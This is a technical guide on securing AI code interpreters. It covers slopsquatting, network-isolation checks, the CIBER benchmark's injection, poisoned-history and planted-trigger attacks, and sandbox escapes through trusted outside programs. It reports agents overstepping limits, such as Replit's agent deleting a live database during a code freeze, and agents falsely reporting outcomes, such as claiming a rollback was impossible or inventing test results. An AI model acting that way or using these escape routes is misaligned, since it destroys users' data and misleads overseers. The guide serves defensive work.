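Live installation is more flexible but needs a connection to a registry, a public collection of packages such as PyPI for Python. Serverless, which makes deployment software, gives package downloads as an example of when to choose AgentCore's public mode, but that mode also gives the code access to the rest of the internet. Live installation also lets the model choose the name of the package to install.

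### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes import or recommend packages that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI, so an attacker who finds out which names models tend to invent can publish harmful packages under them. This attack is called slopsquatting.

Code interpreters are unusually vulnerable to attackers who register package names that models make up. Failed imports are common, and a model usually responds by running `pip install` with the same name and trying again. The installation fails if nobody has registered the name, but if an attacker has, the import works on the second attempt and the user sees only the finished chart, with no sign of the failed import.

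*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models name packages that don't exist. In 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples generated with 16 models, on average at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The study found 205,474 different invented names.

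Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and DeepSeek's rate of 4.8% was no longer far from those of the commercial models. The rates for Python were higher, from 4.4% to 6.0%. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of several companies' products. The study reused the earlier prompts, which may have been in the newer models' training data, so the true rates could be higher.

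Small models invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. One model with about 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the packages it named. Adding relevant reference material to the prompt, known as retrieval, reduced the Python average to 11.5%. Someone who runs a very small model to fit it on a laptop therefore has more reason to forbid live installation than someone using a frontier model.

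So far, few people seem to be registering the package names that models invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had been registered about six months later. One had contained malware, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. If models suggest the registered names as often as the other invented ones, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered package, and many of those packages may be harmless. But at least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries have since removed.

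Agents do act on invented package names. Aikido, a security company, describes an npm (JavaScript) package name that first appeared in model-written instructions for coding agents. Real agents tried to run the package. In January 2026, one of Aikido's researchers registered the name before an attacker could.

Checking that a package exists isn't enough, because an attacker may have published it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested a detector that also checks a package's maintainers and its link to a code repository. In runs with two open models, about half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, but a flag doesn't mean that a package is malicious. Of these 90 flags, 36 were for the name `pil`, and many of those probably came from correct code, since programs import the image package Pillow as `PIL`.

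A module's import name can differ from the name of the package that provides it, so a controller that automatically installs whatever name follows a failed `import` can fetch the wrong package even when the model made no mistake. The controller should install only packages on an approved list.

### Package proxies and a simpler alternative

A package proxy is a server on the operator's network that downloads packages from a registry and keeps copies. The sandbox can reach the proxy but not the internet, and the operator can restrict which packages the proxy supplies. Companies often use one partly because it saves bandwidth.

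The proxy is itself connected to the internet, so a flaw in it can give code a way out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, then entered Hugging Face's systems to find the test's solutions. Because the test measured hacking ability, OpenAI had run it without some of the safeguards used in its released products. JFrog, the proxy's maker, has since fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026).

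GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) offers advice for operators of such proxies:

- Block every function that a program doesn't need for downloading packages, especially administration.
- Let the proxy connect only to the registries it serves, so that someone who takes it over doesn't gain the whole internet.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as connections that stay open or repeated requests for missing packages.
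- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet.

That is a lot of work for one person or a small team. A folder of approved package files is simpler and needs no server. The operator downloads the files once, using the same image as the kernel so that the versions match:

```bash
pip download -d /srv/wheels --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
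```

These options then make the folder available to the kernel's container:

```bash
  -v /srv/wheels:/wheels:ro \
  --env PIP_NO_INDEX=1 --env PIP_FIND_LINKS=/wheels \
```

The model can install any package in the folder, even with `--network none`, and a made-up package name only causes an error. The container also needs a writable folder where installed packages can run compiled code, because the `/tmp` in the earlier command doesn't allow it.

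### Testing whether the network is closed

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case a model published a harmful package on PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The earliest incident dates from January, but Anthropic discovered the problem only in July, when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

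A local operator can automate a basic version of that check. The controller runs it in each new kernel before any of the model's code:

```python
import socket

def network_problems():
    problems = []
    try:
        socket.getaddrinfo("example.com", 443)
        problems.append("can look up outside names")
    except OSError:
        pass
    targets = {"the internet": ("1.1.1.1", 443),
               "a metadata service": ("169.254.169.254", 80)}
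    for name, address in targets.items():
        try:
            socket.create_connection(address, timeout=2).close()
            problems.append(f"can connect to {name}")
        except OSError:
            pass
    return problems
```

The list should be empty both with no network and with the closed Docker network. The lookup test matters most, because a sandbox with AgentCore's original leak would pass the other two. The operator should add the addresses of the local database, router and model server to `targets`. If there is a proxy, the controller also needs to request a forbidden site through it and confirm that the proxy refuses.

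## Open Interpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter under hostile instructions

Sandboxes and closed networks limit what harmful code can do. CIBER, a benchmark from February 2026, measured how often an attacker can get a model to write and run such code in the first place. It tested two open systems with different approaches to safety. Open Interpreter runs code on the user's computer and relies on the model's judgement and the user's approval. OpenCodeInterpreter, a research project from 2024, doesn't ask for the user's approval, but it uses a sandbox and checks the code's syntax.

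### Open Interpreter's confirmation step

The original Python version of Open Interpreter works in a terminal. When Willison tried it in November 2024 and asked for the largest files on the desktop, it showed Python code with the prompt "Would you like to run this code? (y/n)". After he approved, it ran the code directly on the computer and listed the files.

Starting Open Interpreter with the option `-y` lets it run code without the user's approval. A customisation example in the project's 2024 instructions also tells the model to run shell commands with their own `-y` option so that the user doesn't have to confirm them. This removes a second chance to stop an action such as a software installation.

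Open Interpreter's safety page lists the model's alignment, its training to behave as people intend, as one of the primary safety mechanisms. GPT-4, for example, refuses to run a command that deletes everything on the disk. According to the page, alignment helps less with local models such as Mistral, which have "little or no alignment". People who choose a local interpreter for privacy often run such models.

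Open Interpreter also has an optional safe mode, which forces the confirmation step on and scans the code with semgrep, a tool that searches for known bad patterns. Open Interpreter's *Safe Mode* calls the feature experimental and gives no guarantees. Willison wasn't convinced by scanning and preferred a sandbox.

### Should a person approve each run?

User approval can protect files that have to be inside the sandbox, because the user has information that the model and the sandbox lack, such as which folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts. Approval can also catch unrequested actions that are harmless in themselves. In one study in Rashidi's survey, agents took such actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. A user who reads Python and sees five lines at a time has a fair chance of noticing one.

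Besides the users who can't read Python or lose concentration, some stop reviewing code altogether. Anthropic reports that many users of its coding agent set up blanket permissions for convenience, including rules that allow a script interpreter such as Python. The agent can then run any Python code without asking. Longer programs are hard to review even for attentive users. Zed, which makes a code editor, writes in *Sandboxing* that permission prompts are of limited use when an agent wants to run a complicated script.

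A persistent kernel makes review harder still. Suppose the program asks for approval of this line:

```python
clean(orders)
```

The effect depends on what `clean` does, and the model may have defined it ten runs earlier or imported it from a file. The user would have to remember every earlier run to know what they are approving.

Approval also has to come before any code runs. Rashidi lists a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that could let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project (CVE-2025-59536).

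One way to make approval more useful is to ask less often. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex, a sandbox that limits what the code can do and a policy for when the agent must ask for approval. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs to go beyond it. The current, Codex-based Open Interpreter has the same policies. The Python version continues as a community project, according to GitPedia's *Openinterpreter*.

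This is the better design for most people. A request to leave the sandbox is rare enough to get some attention, and it is easier to understand than a page of Python. But nobody reviews what the code does to files inside the sandbox, so the user still needs copies elsewhere. Codex can also send requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. This avoids user fatigue, but text that misled the first model might also mislead the reviewer.

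### OpenCodeInterpreter's sandbox and syntax checks

In *OpenCodeInterpreter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) aimed to improve the quality of code, not its security. They trained open models on 68,000 conversations in which a model writes code, receives the result or a user's comments, and revises the code. On two sets of programming problems, the 6.7-billion-parameter version's average score rose from 75.1 to 81.9 when it received the result of running its first attempt.

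The project's demo runs code in a Jupyter kernel. Its main program, published on Hugging Face, takes the code from the model's reply, runs it without asking for approval and returns the output, for up to three rounds. It checks the syntax only to recognise Python and to catch calls to `input()`.

Any check for dangerous code must therefore be in another part of the software. In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) list three protections: an isolated environment, a scan for forbidden syntax before the code runs, and cleaning of the output. They call the system "Secure-by-Design".

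A disclaimer for the OpenCodeInterpreter demo says the project is for academic purposes and "not designed to be fully secure". The hosted demo doesn't let users install packages or read and write files, but its notice recommends installing the system on their own hardware for an "unrestricted experience". A local installation may not have the same restrictions.

### How CIBER attacks an interpreter

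The harmful tasks come from *RedCode* (2024), a benchmark with 4,050 prompts that ask agents to run risky code. Ba and colleagues use 25 scenarios from it, such as deleting files, reading sensitive ones or starting processes that overload the system. (*RedCodeAgent* (2025), a related project, counts 27.) They deliver each task in four ways:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the test does |
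|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | the user's message | surrounds the harmful request with insistent text, or presents harmful code as something to debug |
| Indirect prompt injection | what comes back from tools | puts harmful code in the output that the model reads, or replaces the model's own code |
| Poisoned history | the stored conversation | adds a fake exchange in which the assistant ran harmful code and received praise |
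| Planted trigger | the system prompt | adds a rule to carry out the attack when a certain word appears |

In the direct attack, the user is the attacker. The indirect attack most resembles the malicious spreadsheet discussed earlier. Poisoned history is possible wherever a program loads old conversations, as Open Interpreter can, because somebody may have edited the saved file. The planted trigger requires access to the system prompt, and an attacker with that access can often do worse things directly. However, a user who copies a long system prompt from a website could still copy a trigger with it.

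Each task also comes in three wordings. For example, a prompt to list the files in a folder can be a one-sentence request, describe the program step by step, or contain the finished code.

Ba and colleagues tested three of OpenCodeInterpreter's own models on that system, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini on Open Interpreter. With 30 test cases per scenario, this gives:

- 25 scenarios × 30 cases × 4 attacks × 3 wordings × 6 models = 54,000 tests
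- GPT-3.5-Turbo on OpenCodeInterpreter, one-sentence requests only: 25 × 30 × 4 = 3,000 tests

Nobody could approve that many runs by hand, so the results show how Open Interpreter behaves without meaningful human approval. Both systems also ran in Docker containers, whereas the original Open Interpreter normally runs on the user's own machine, so the benchmark leaves out the biggest practical difference between the two systems.

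### Why a refusal in words isn't evidence of safety

A code interpreter produces both text and actions, and the text may not match the actions. A reply might begin with "I can't recommend this" and still include code that deletes a file, as an illustration. A controller like the one in OpenCodeInterpreter's demo would find and run that code. A model can also delete the file in its first step and apologise in its last. A test that checks only the final answer would record a refusal in both cases, even though the file had been deleted.

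The opposite error is just as easy to make. A model may write that it has deleted a file when the command failed.

CIBER therefore inspects the container after each attack. It compares checksums to detect changed files, compares settings with a backup, and looks for new processes. If the container's state shows that the attack worked, the test counts as a success for the attacker, whatever the model wrote. If the model complied but the state shows no effect, the test counts as an attempt. Everything else counts as a rejection. The benchmark then repairs the damage, and it replaces the container after each batch of 30 cases.

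This method works well for deleted files but less well for stolen information, because reading a file changes nothing. When a model displays the contents of a password file, the published rules count that as a sign of intent, which on its own would be scored only as an attempt. Yet Ba and colleagues report some of their highest success rates for reading sensitive files, and they don't explain how those cases qualified as successes.

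### Results by attack method

These are the attack success rates for one-sentence requests, with 750 tests behind each model's result for each attack:

| Attack | Open Interpreter, three models | OpenCodeInterpreter, four models | GPT-3.5-Turbo on Open Interpreter | GPT-3.5-Turbo on OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned history | 76.6% | 70.9% | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Indirect injection | 65.5% | 76.5% | 69.6% | 72.4% |
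| Direct injection | 64.7% | 55.5% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Planted trigger | 33.9% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Overall | 60.2% | 53.3% | 63.2% | 60.0% |

Across seven combinations of model and system, 56.3% of the attacks succeeded and the systems rejected only 11.3%. Poisoning the conversation history worked best, with a 73.3% success rate. Ba and colleagues conclude that defences concentrate on the user's message and neglect conversation history and tool output. That is a sound warning for anyone building a controller, though some of the results for indirect attacks need a closer look.

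Success also depended on the wording of the request. Averaged over the six main models, step-by-step descriptions succeeded in 62.5% of tests, one-sentence requests in 55.6% and finished code in 48.4%. Descriptions may have done better because detailed instructions help the model write code that works. Ba and colleagues call the descriptions a disguise, because they contain no code for a filter to recognise, but one-sentence requests contain no code either and succeeded less often. GPT-3.5-Turbo was an exception on Open Interpreter, where direct requests with finished code succeeded 90.0% of the time.

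### The same model on both systems

The two right-hand columns of the table give the fairest comparison, because both are for GPT-3.5-Turbo. OpenCodeInterpreter's advantage is only 3.2 points overall, and it comes entirely from poisoned history. Averaged over the other three attacks, OpenCodeInterpreter did slightly worse, at 57.5% against 55.2% for Open Interpreter.

Ba and colleagues attribute the 20.2-point gain against poisoned history to OpenCodeInterpreter's isolation of the running code from the conversation. This is hard to accept because the demo still builds each prompt from the conversation, so the model reads the fake exchange even when the code runs in a separate process.

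Another possible explanation for most of the gain is that the sandbox or the syntax checks blocked the attacks. With poisoned history, the rejection rate rose from 0% on Open Interpreter to 14.9% on OpenCodeInterpreter. It was also 14.9% in the indirect tests on OpenCodeInterpreter, where the model had no chance to refuse, so these protections may have stopped much the same scenarios in both sets of tests. It is unclear why the same protections gained only 5.5 points against direct requests.

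With planted triggers, OpenCodeInterpreter did 9.5 points worse. For this attack, the success rate is the share of tests in which the model obeyed the planted rule, multiplied by the share of those in which the harmful code then worked:

- Open Interpreter: 45.3% × 62.9% = 28.5%
- OpenCodeInterpreter: 65.9% × 57.7% = 38.0%

OpenCodeInterpreter's protections helped a little once the model had obeyed a hostile instruction. The system still did worse because the model obeyed more often, before a sandbox or filter could act. This may be due to how the system presents its prompts, or to the adapter that Ba and colleagues wrote to connect GPT-3.5-Turbo. OpenCodeInterpreter's developers guarantee compatibility only with their own models.

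Those models almost never obeyed the planted rule. Ba and colleagues first attribute this to specialised training that taught the models to respect the system's limits, but later say that the models couldn't follow such complicated rules. The later explanation is more plausible, since the training was about writing correct code. If it is right, an operator who replaced the model with a more capable one would lose the protection.

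### Injection tests that bypassed the model

The indirect attack on Open Interpreter put harmful code into the output of a run, and the model had to read that code and write it out again. The test on OpenCodeInterpreter replaced the model's code with the harmful code just before execution. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the model no chance to refuse, but they still use the results to compare the two systems' resistance to injection.

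The model hardly mattered. A 7-billion-parameter OpenCodeInterpreter model had the same success rate (75.7%) and rejection rate (16.5%) for all three wordings of the request, as expected if the test replaces the code regardless of the wording.

An attacker who can replace code on its way from the model to the kernel already controls the controller. A malicious spreadsheet can't do that by itself, so these results don't show how often OpenCodeInterpreter's models would follow injected instructions. Without the indirect tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average success rate is 61.0% on Open Interpreter and 55.6% on OpenCodeInterpreter, a somewhat larger advantage for the system with a sandbox.

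The swapped-code tests still measure what OpenCodeInterpreter's protections stop without help from the model. On average, 76.5% of the attacks succeeded, so the sandbox and syntax checks together stopped less than a quarter. That is weak for something called secure by design, though unsurprising given how easily code gets past syntax filters.

### Whether capable models are easier to attack

Ba and colleagues argue that more capable models can be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully, including hostile ones. The evidence comes from Open Interpreter, again with one-sentence requests:

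| Attack | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned history | 87.1% | 79.1% | 63.6% |
| Indirect injection | 69.6% | 68.7% | 58.3% |
| Direct injection | 67.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| Planted trigger | 28.5% | 59.3% | 13.7% |
| Overall | 63.2% | 69.3% | 48.0% |
| Rejections | 1.1% | 5.7% | 22.5% |

GPT-4o has a higher overall rate than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but planted triggers account for all the difference. On the other three attacks, GPT-4o's average is 2 points lower. The argument makes sense for planted triggers, because a model has to retain a conditional rule and apply it at the right moment.

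It doesn't fit well with GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three, which had the lowest success rate for every attack and the lowest overall rate of any combination in the benchmark. Ba and colleagues say that the GPT-5 generation changed the pattern because of the model's scale. But OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, and the name "mini" doesn't suggest a large one. Safety training probably matters more than either size or general ability, though three models from one company are too few to establish that.

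Even 48.0% is far too high to rely on. An operator with the best model in the benchmark would still need the sandbox.

### What counted as harm

The overall rate of 56.3% covers scenarios ranging from deleting files to writing code with weak encryption or a biased rule, so it isn't the chance that an attack does damage. The systems resisted obvious destruction much better than the subtler tasks. *RedCode* found a similar pattern. According to Rashidi, the agents it tested were more likely to reject risky operations on the operating system than code that was merely buggy.

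Some of the benchmark's subtler tasks are harmless in a sandbox. One is to list the files in the folder `/app/`, which holds nothing secret in a well-prepared container. In *Hijacked the OpenAI Assistant Code Interpreter Successfully?*, a years-old thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of the company's hosted interpreter reported getting a list of the server's files, and another replied that no damage was possible because it was a sandbox.

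On a laptop without a sandbox, the same request could reveal private documents. The model isn't necessarily wrong to comply, since many ordinary analyses also start by listing files. Whether complying causes harm depends on what the operator has left accessible to the code, which a success rate from a test container doesn't measure.

### Defences that Ba and colleagues propose

The paper recommends three defences but doesn't test them. One is a separate model that assesses the intent of each request before the interpreter writes any code. It could catch a direct request to delete system files, however politely worded, but it wouldn't catch an instruction in a spreadsheet, because the user has asked only for a chart when the check runs.

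Another defense against poisoned history is to sign each genuine turn of the conversation so that nobody can insert a fake one. The controller has to keep the signing key where the kernel can't reach it. For a single user, it may be enough to store the history where the kernel can't write and not to load conversations from strangers.

The most ambitious proposal is to mark all data from tools as untrusted and to require approval, or some other check, before that data can become code. In data analysis, nearly every program after the first depends on something the model has read in a file, so applying the rule strictly would require approval at almost every step and bring back the problem of users who click yes without reading. The rule is more practical when limited to a few consequential actions, such as opening the network or overwriting an original file.

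### Testing a current interpreter

The newest model CIBER covers, GPT-5-mini, came out in August 2025. The software is also old. Ecosyste.ms' 2025 directory entry, *OpenCodeInterpreter*, dates the last change to the project's code to May 2024, and Ba and colleagues describe the Open Interpreter design that the Codex-based version replaced.

The figures could overstate the current risk if refusals have improved since then. They could also understate it, because CIBER uses fixed and fairly simple templates, while a real attacker can try again. *RedCodeAgent* automates such retries and reports high success and few rejections against several coding agents.

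The newer design also has weaknesses. Rashidi describes Pwn2Own Berlin, a 2026 hacking contest where contestants demonstrated flaws in the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. The rules excluded tricks that only change what a model writes, so each entry had to cross a security boundary. Open Interpreter is based on Codex and may share its flaws, so its users should install updates promptly.

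An operator can test their own system for prompt injection with a harmless instruction. One cell of a spreadsheet contains an instruction to create a file called `marker.txt` in the output folder, while the user asks only for a chart. After each run, the operator checks from the host whether the file exists and ignores what the model wrote about it. Each run needs a new session and an empty output folder.

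Thirty independent attempts are usually enough to reveal a serious weakness. If the injection works one time in ten, the chance of missing it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it works one time in a hundred, that chance is 74%, so 30 failed attempts do not justify opening the network or removing the sandbox.

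## Lost data, stale variables and unsafe output files

A kernel with no network or host access can still delete the only copy of a spreadsheet if the user put it in the kernel's folder. It can also return a wrong total, or save a file that does damage when somebody opens it outside the sandbox. None of this breaks the sandbox's rules, so the operator has to protect against it through file handling and checks on results.

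### Deletion inside permitted folders

Most documented losses come from coding agents, which handle files much as a code interpreter does but usually have more access. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of cases and deleted them in 39%, and the rest involved leaked secrets. A sandbox could have helped in the 42% of cases where the harm reached outside the project folder, but the rest happened inside it, where the agent was supposed to be working.

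Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a serious loss than about one they quickly reversed.

The best-known case involves Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs web applications. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent on an application with a live database. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent still had permission to write to the database. It deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

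The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback covers database changes. A model's account of what is recoverable may be only a guess, so after a loss the user should stop the session and check the recovery options directly. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

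In September 2026, a developer lost far more files despite telling Claude Code to repair copies of some financial software and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last one required a new test copy, so the agent deleted the old one. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, and these pointed to the live files.

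The agent had written a Python script for the deletion. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the script guarded against symbolic links, a more common kind of pointer, but not against junctions. In 103 seconds it removed 7,332 files from the old copy and 48,218 live ones. It also destroyed the earlier versions that the program Git had stored, because they were on the same disk. Git could still list thousands of file names but not restore their contents.

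The only source for this story is one person's Reddit post, which is no longer available, but the technical explanation is plausible. Python's standard function for deleting a folder, `shutil.rmtree`, stopped deleting the contents of junctions in version 3.8, so it would probably have been safer than the custom script.

### Read-only inputs, working copies and snapshots

The easiest protection is to mount the uploads read-only, as the earlier Docker command does. Most analyses still work, because they write their results to a new file.

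Some tasks require changes to the files themselves. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some lecture notes and went to lunch. The agent deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). The agent said it had found only one wrong page number. Baude recovered everything from earlier versions saved by Dropbox, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*.

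For such tasks, the controller should give the kernel a copy and keep the originals where the code can't reach them, because telling the model to leave them alone doesn't guarantee that it will. A container also makes stray links less dangerous. If the copy contains a symbolic link to a folder the operator hasn't mounted, the link leads nowhere inside the container.

After the session, the controller can list what changed before it replaces anything:

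```bash
diff -rq --no-dereference /srv/chat-42/original /srv/chat-42/output
```

The result lists every file that is new, missing or different. Users don't need to know Python to understand it, and they would be unlikely to overlook 48,000 missing files.

A working copy protects the originals but not the hours of work since the session began. For long sessions, the controller can save a snapshot of the folder before each run:

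```bash
cp -a --reflink=auto /srv/chat-42/output /srv/snapshots/chat-42/run-07
```

On some file systems, such as Btrfs, this takes almost no space until the files change. On others it makes an ordinary copy, so 20 snapshots of a 100 MB folder need 2 GB. Hard links aren't a safe way to save that space, because a hard link is a second name for the same file, and code that edits the file in place would change the snapshot too.

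The snapshots also have to be out of the code's reach. In a case reported by Tom's Hardware in March 2026, Claude Code wiped a website's database with 2.5 years of records, along with the snapshots that its owner had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day, but someone running an interpreter at home wouldn't have that help. The code can also delete Git's history if it is stored in the working folder. As Zhong and colleagues point out, Git also skips files that the user has excluded, which often include large ones and, in data analysis, could include the data itself.

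Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does most of this automatically. It holds the agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. By default, it also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command affected. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate stayed at 99%. YoloFS must run inside the Linux kernel, though, so a small operator may prefer copies and a list of changes.

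Snapshots can be fast enough to take frequently. DeltaBox, one system in Rashidi's survey, saves or restores an agent's state in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed.

Restoring files doesn't restore the kernel's variables. If the controller restores yesterday's table but leaves the kernel running, the model may keep using a version in memory that no longer matches the disk. The controller should restart the kernel at the same time and tell the model it has done so.

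### How a repaired cell raises prices twice

Leftover variables can also produce a wrong answer when no file is missing and nothing has gone wrong with the sandbox. Suppose a user uploads a price list and asks for a 20% increase. One of the products costs 100. The model loads the list and sends this cell:

```python
prices["price"] = prices["price"] * 1.2
prices.to_csv("/outputs/new_prices.csv", index=False)
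```

The folder is called `/output`, so the second line fails. By then the first line has already changed the table. The model corrects the folder name and sends both lines again:

| Step | Price in memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load the list | 100 | no error |
| First run | 120 | error: the folder doesn't exist |
| Repaired run | 144 | no error, and the file contains 144 |

The user asked for a 20% increase and got 44%. The repair fixed the reported error, and nothing in the last run points to a problem. Someone who knows the product might notice that its price is 144 instead of 120, but the mistake is hard to spot in a list of 2,000 odd prices.

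The first line is dangerous because it overwrites its own input. This version gives 120 however often it runs:

```python
prices["new_price"] = prices["price"] * 1.2
```

An operator can ask for this style in the system prompt. The controller can also add a sentence to every error it returns, such as "Lines before the error have already taken effect." This warning takes a dozen tokens and addresses the mistake in the example, although the model may still ignore it.

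Another common cause of stale results is a corrected upload. The user fixes an error in `prices.csv` and uploads the file again under the same name. The kernel still holds the old table in `prices`, and the model may use that instead of loading the new file. The controller can detect the change, so it should tell the model to reload the file.

### Restarting and rerunning everything

People have had the same trouble with notebooks for years, since Jupyter lets them run cells in any order and keeps variables in memory after the cells that created them are deleted. In 2019 João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues published a study of 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub. They tried to rerun about 860,000 of them, but only 24% ran without an error and only 4% produced the same results. Many of the failures came from missing packages or data files, and some mismatches were probably harmless, such as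 dates or random numbers, so the figures overstate the problem of leftover state. They still show that a saved notebook is weak evidence of what its code will do when rerun.

Nobody seems to have repeated this on a similar scale for notebooks written by chat models. CaveAgent's 40-turn variable-tracking tests are closer to the problem but much smaller. Zhong and colleagues found that, in harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, sometimes with invented test results. Those cases were all failures to begin with, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary analyses, but they do suggest that a model's confident summary is weak evidence that its numbers are right.

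The standard check for leftover state is to start a new kernel and run the whole analysis from the beginning. With an interpreter, the operator has to decide what "the whole analysis" means. Replaying every cell from the log, including the failed one, would raise the price to 120 and then to 144, and the check would confirm the wrong answer. The controller should leave out the failed runs:

```python
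def replay(log):
    km.restart_kernel(now=True)
    kc.wait_for_ready(timeout=60)
    return [run(code) for code, status in log if status == "ok"]
```

Now the repaired cell runs once, the new file contains 120, and the difference from 144 reveals the mistake. If a later cell depended on something a failed cell had created, the replay stops with a `NameError`. The check works best in a second container with fresh copies of the input files and an empty output folder, so the user doesn't lose the running session.

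A rerun needs fresh inputs because state can survive in files. If the model had saved the raised prices over the original `prices.csv`, a new kernel would load 120 and calculate 144 again. Conversely, a correct analysis can give a different result the second time if it reads a database that changes every minute or draws a random sample without a fixed seed.

Leaving out failed runs doesn't help if the model ran the same cell twice without an error, perhaps to display the table again, because the log contains both runs and the replay repeats them. For important results, the operator can have the model write one complete script that goes from the input file to the answer, and run only that script in the new kernel. The script may contain new mistakes, but if its result differs from the original, the operator at least knows to look for an error.

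No amount of rerunning finds a mistake that gives the same result every time. Take the earlier table of orders, with totals of 200, 170 and 80 for the three regions, and add an order of 60 whose region is blank. By default, pandas leaves rows with a blank region out of the grouped totals, so the result still adds up to 450 when the orders are worth 510. A simple comparison catches this:

```python
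totals = orders.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
assert totals.sum() == orders["amount"].sum()
```

The comparison should allow a tiny rounding difference when the amounts are decimals. Counting the rows before and after a join is another useful check, and such checks take little effort. But they can't detect whether the model chose the wrong column. If `amount` includes tax and the user wanted figures without it, every check still passes, so someone who knows the data has to catch the mistake.

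### Pillar's findings about trusted programs outside

Even a correct analysis ends with files leaving the sandbox. In July 2026 Pillar Security published seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that the agent almost always escaped without breaking the sandbox itself. It wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside later ran the file or followed its settings.

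Many such programs run alongside a code editor. One finds Python installations and runs them to check their versions, another asks Git for changes, and a third runs a project's saved tasks. Their developers assumed that a person had written the files these programs use.

| Product | What led outside the sandbox | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | settings for automatic actions, Git settings and a Python environment, in three separate findings | fixed all three |
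| Codex | a Git command that the tool treated as safe because of its name | fixed, and paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | access to Docker's control socket | Cursor fixed it, OpenAI called the report informational, and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |
| Antigravity | a file of editor tasks, and a macOS sandbox that allowed whatever it didn't forbid | Google downgraded both reports as difficult to exploit |

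The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches, but the individual replies collected in Miner's (2026) *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* show fixes only from Cursor and OpenAI. Miner adds that Pillar's posts list no fix for either Antigravity finding, and advises Cursor users to run version 3.1.2 or later.

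Google's reason for the downgrade was that an attacker would first have to get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. That makes the attack harder, but developers often open strangers' projects. Pillar sells software that monitors what happens to files written by agents, so it benefits if people conclude that a sandbox isn't enough, but the vendors' fixes support the findings.

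Cohen and colleagues recommend asking which files the agent can write and which outside programs rely on them. The same questions apply to a Jupyter kernel.

### Shared folders

An interpreter that only makes charts works with fewer helper programs than a code editor does, but a user can add more by giving it access to the wrong folder. If the output folder is inside a software project, an editor may act on settings that the model's code leaves there. Dropbox would also copy the files to the computers of anyone who shares the folder.

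ipybox shows how easily this happens, because its default rules let the code write to IPython's settings folder. IPython runs start-up scripts from that folder, so a script left there could run without any sandbox the next time the user opens IPython. Giving the kernel a separate settings folder closes this route.

The output folder should be used only for output. Nobody should open it as a project in an editor or start Python in it, and the controller should pass on only the file types the user asked for.

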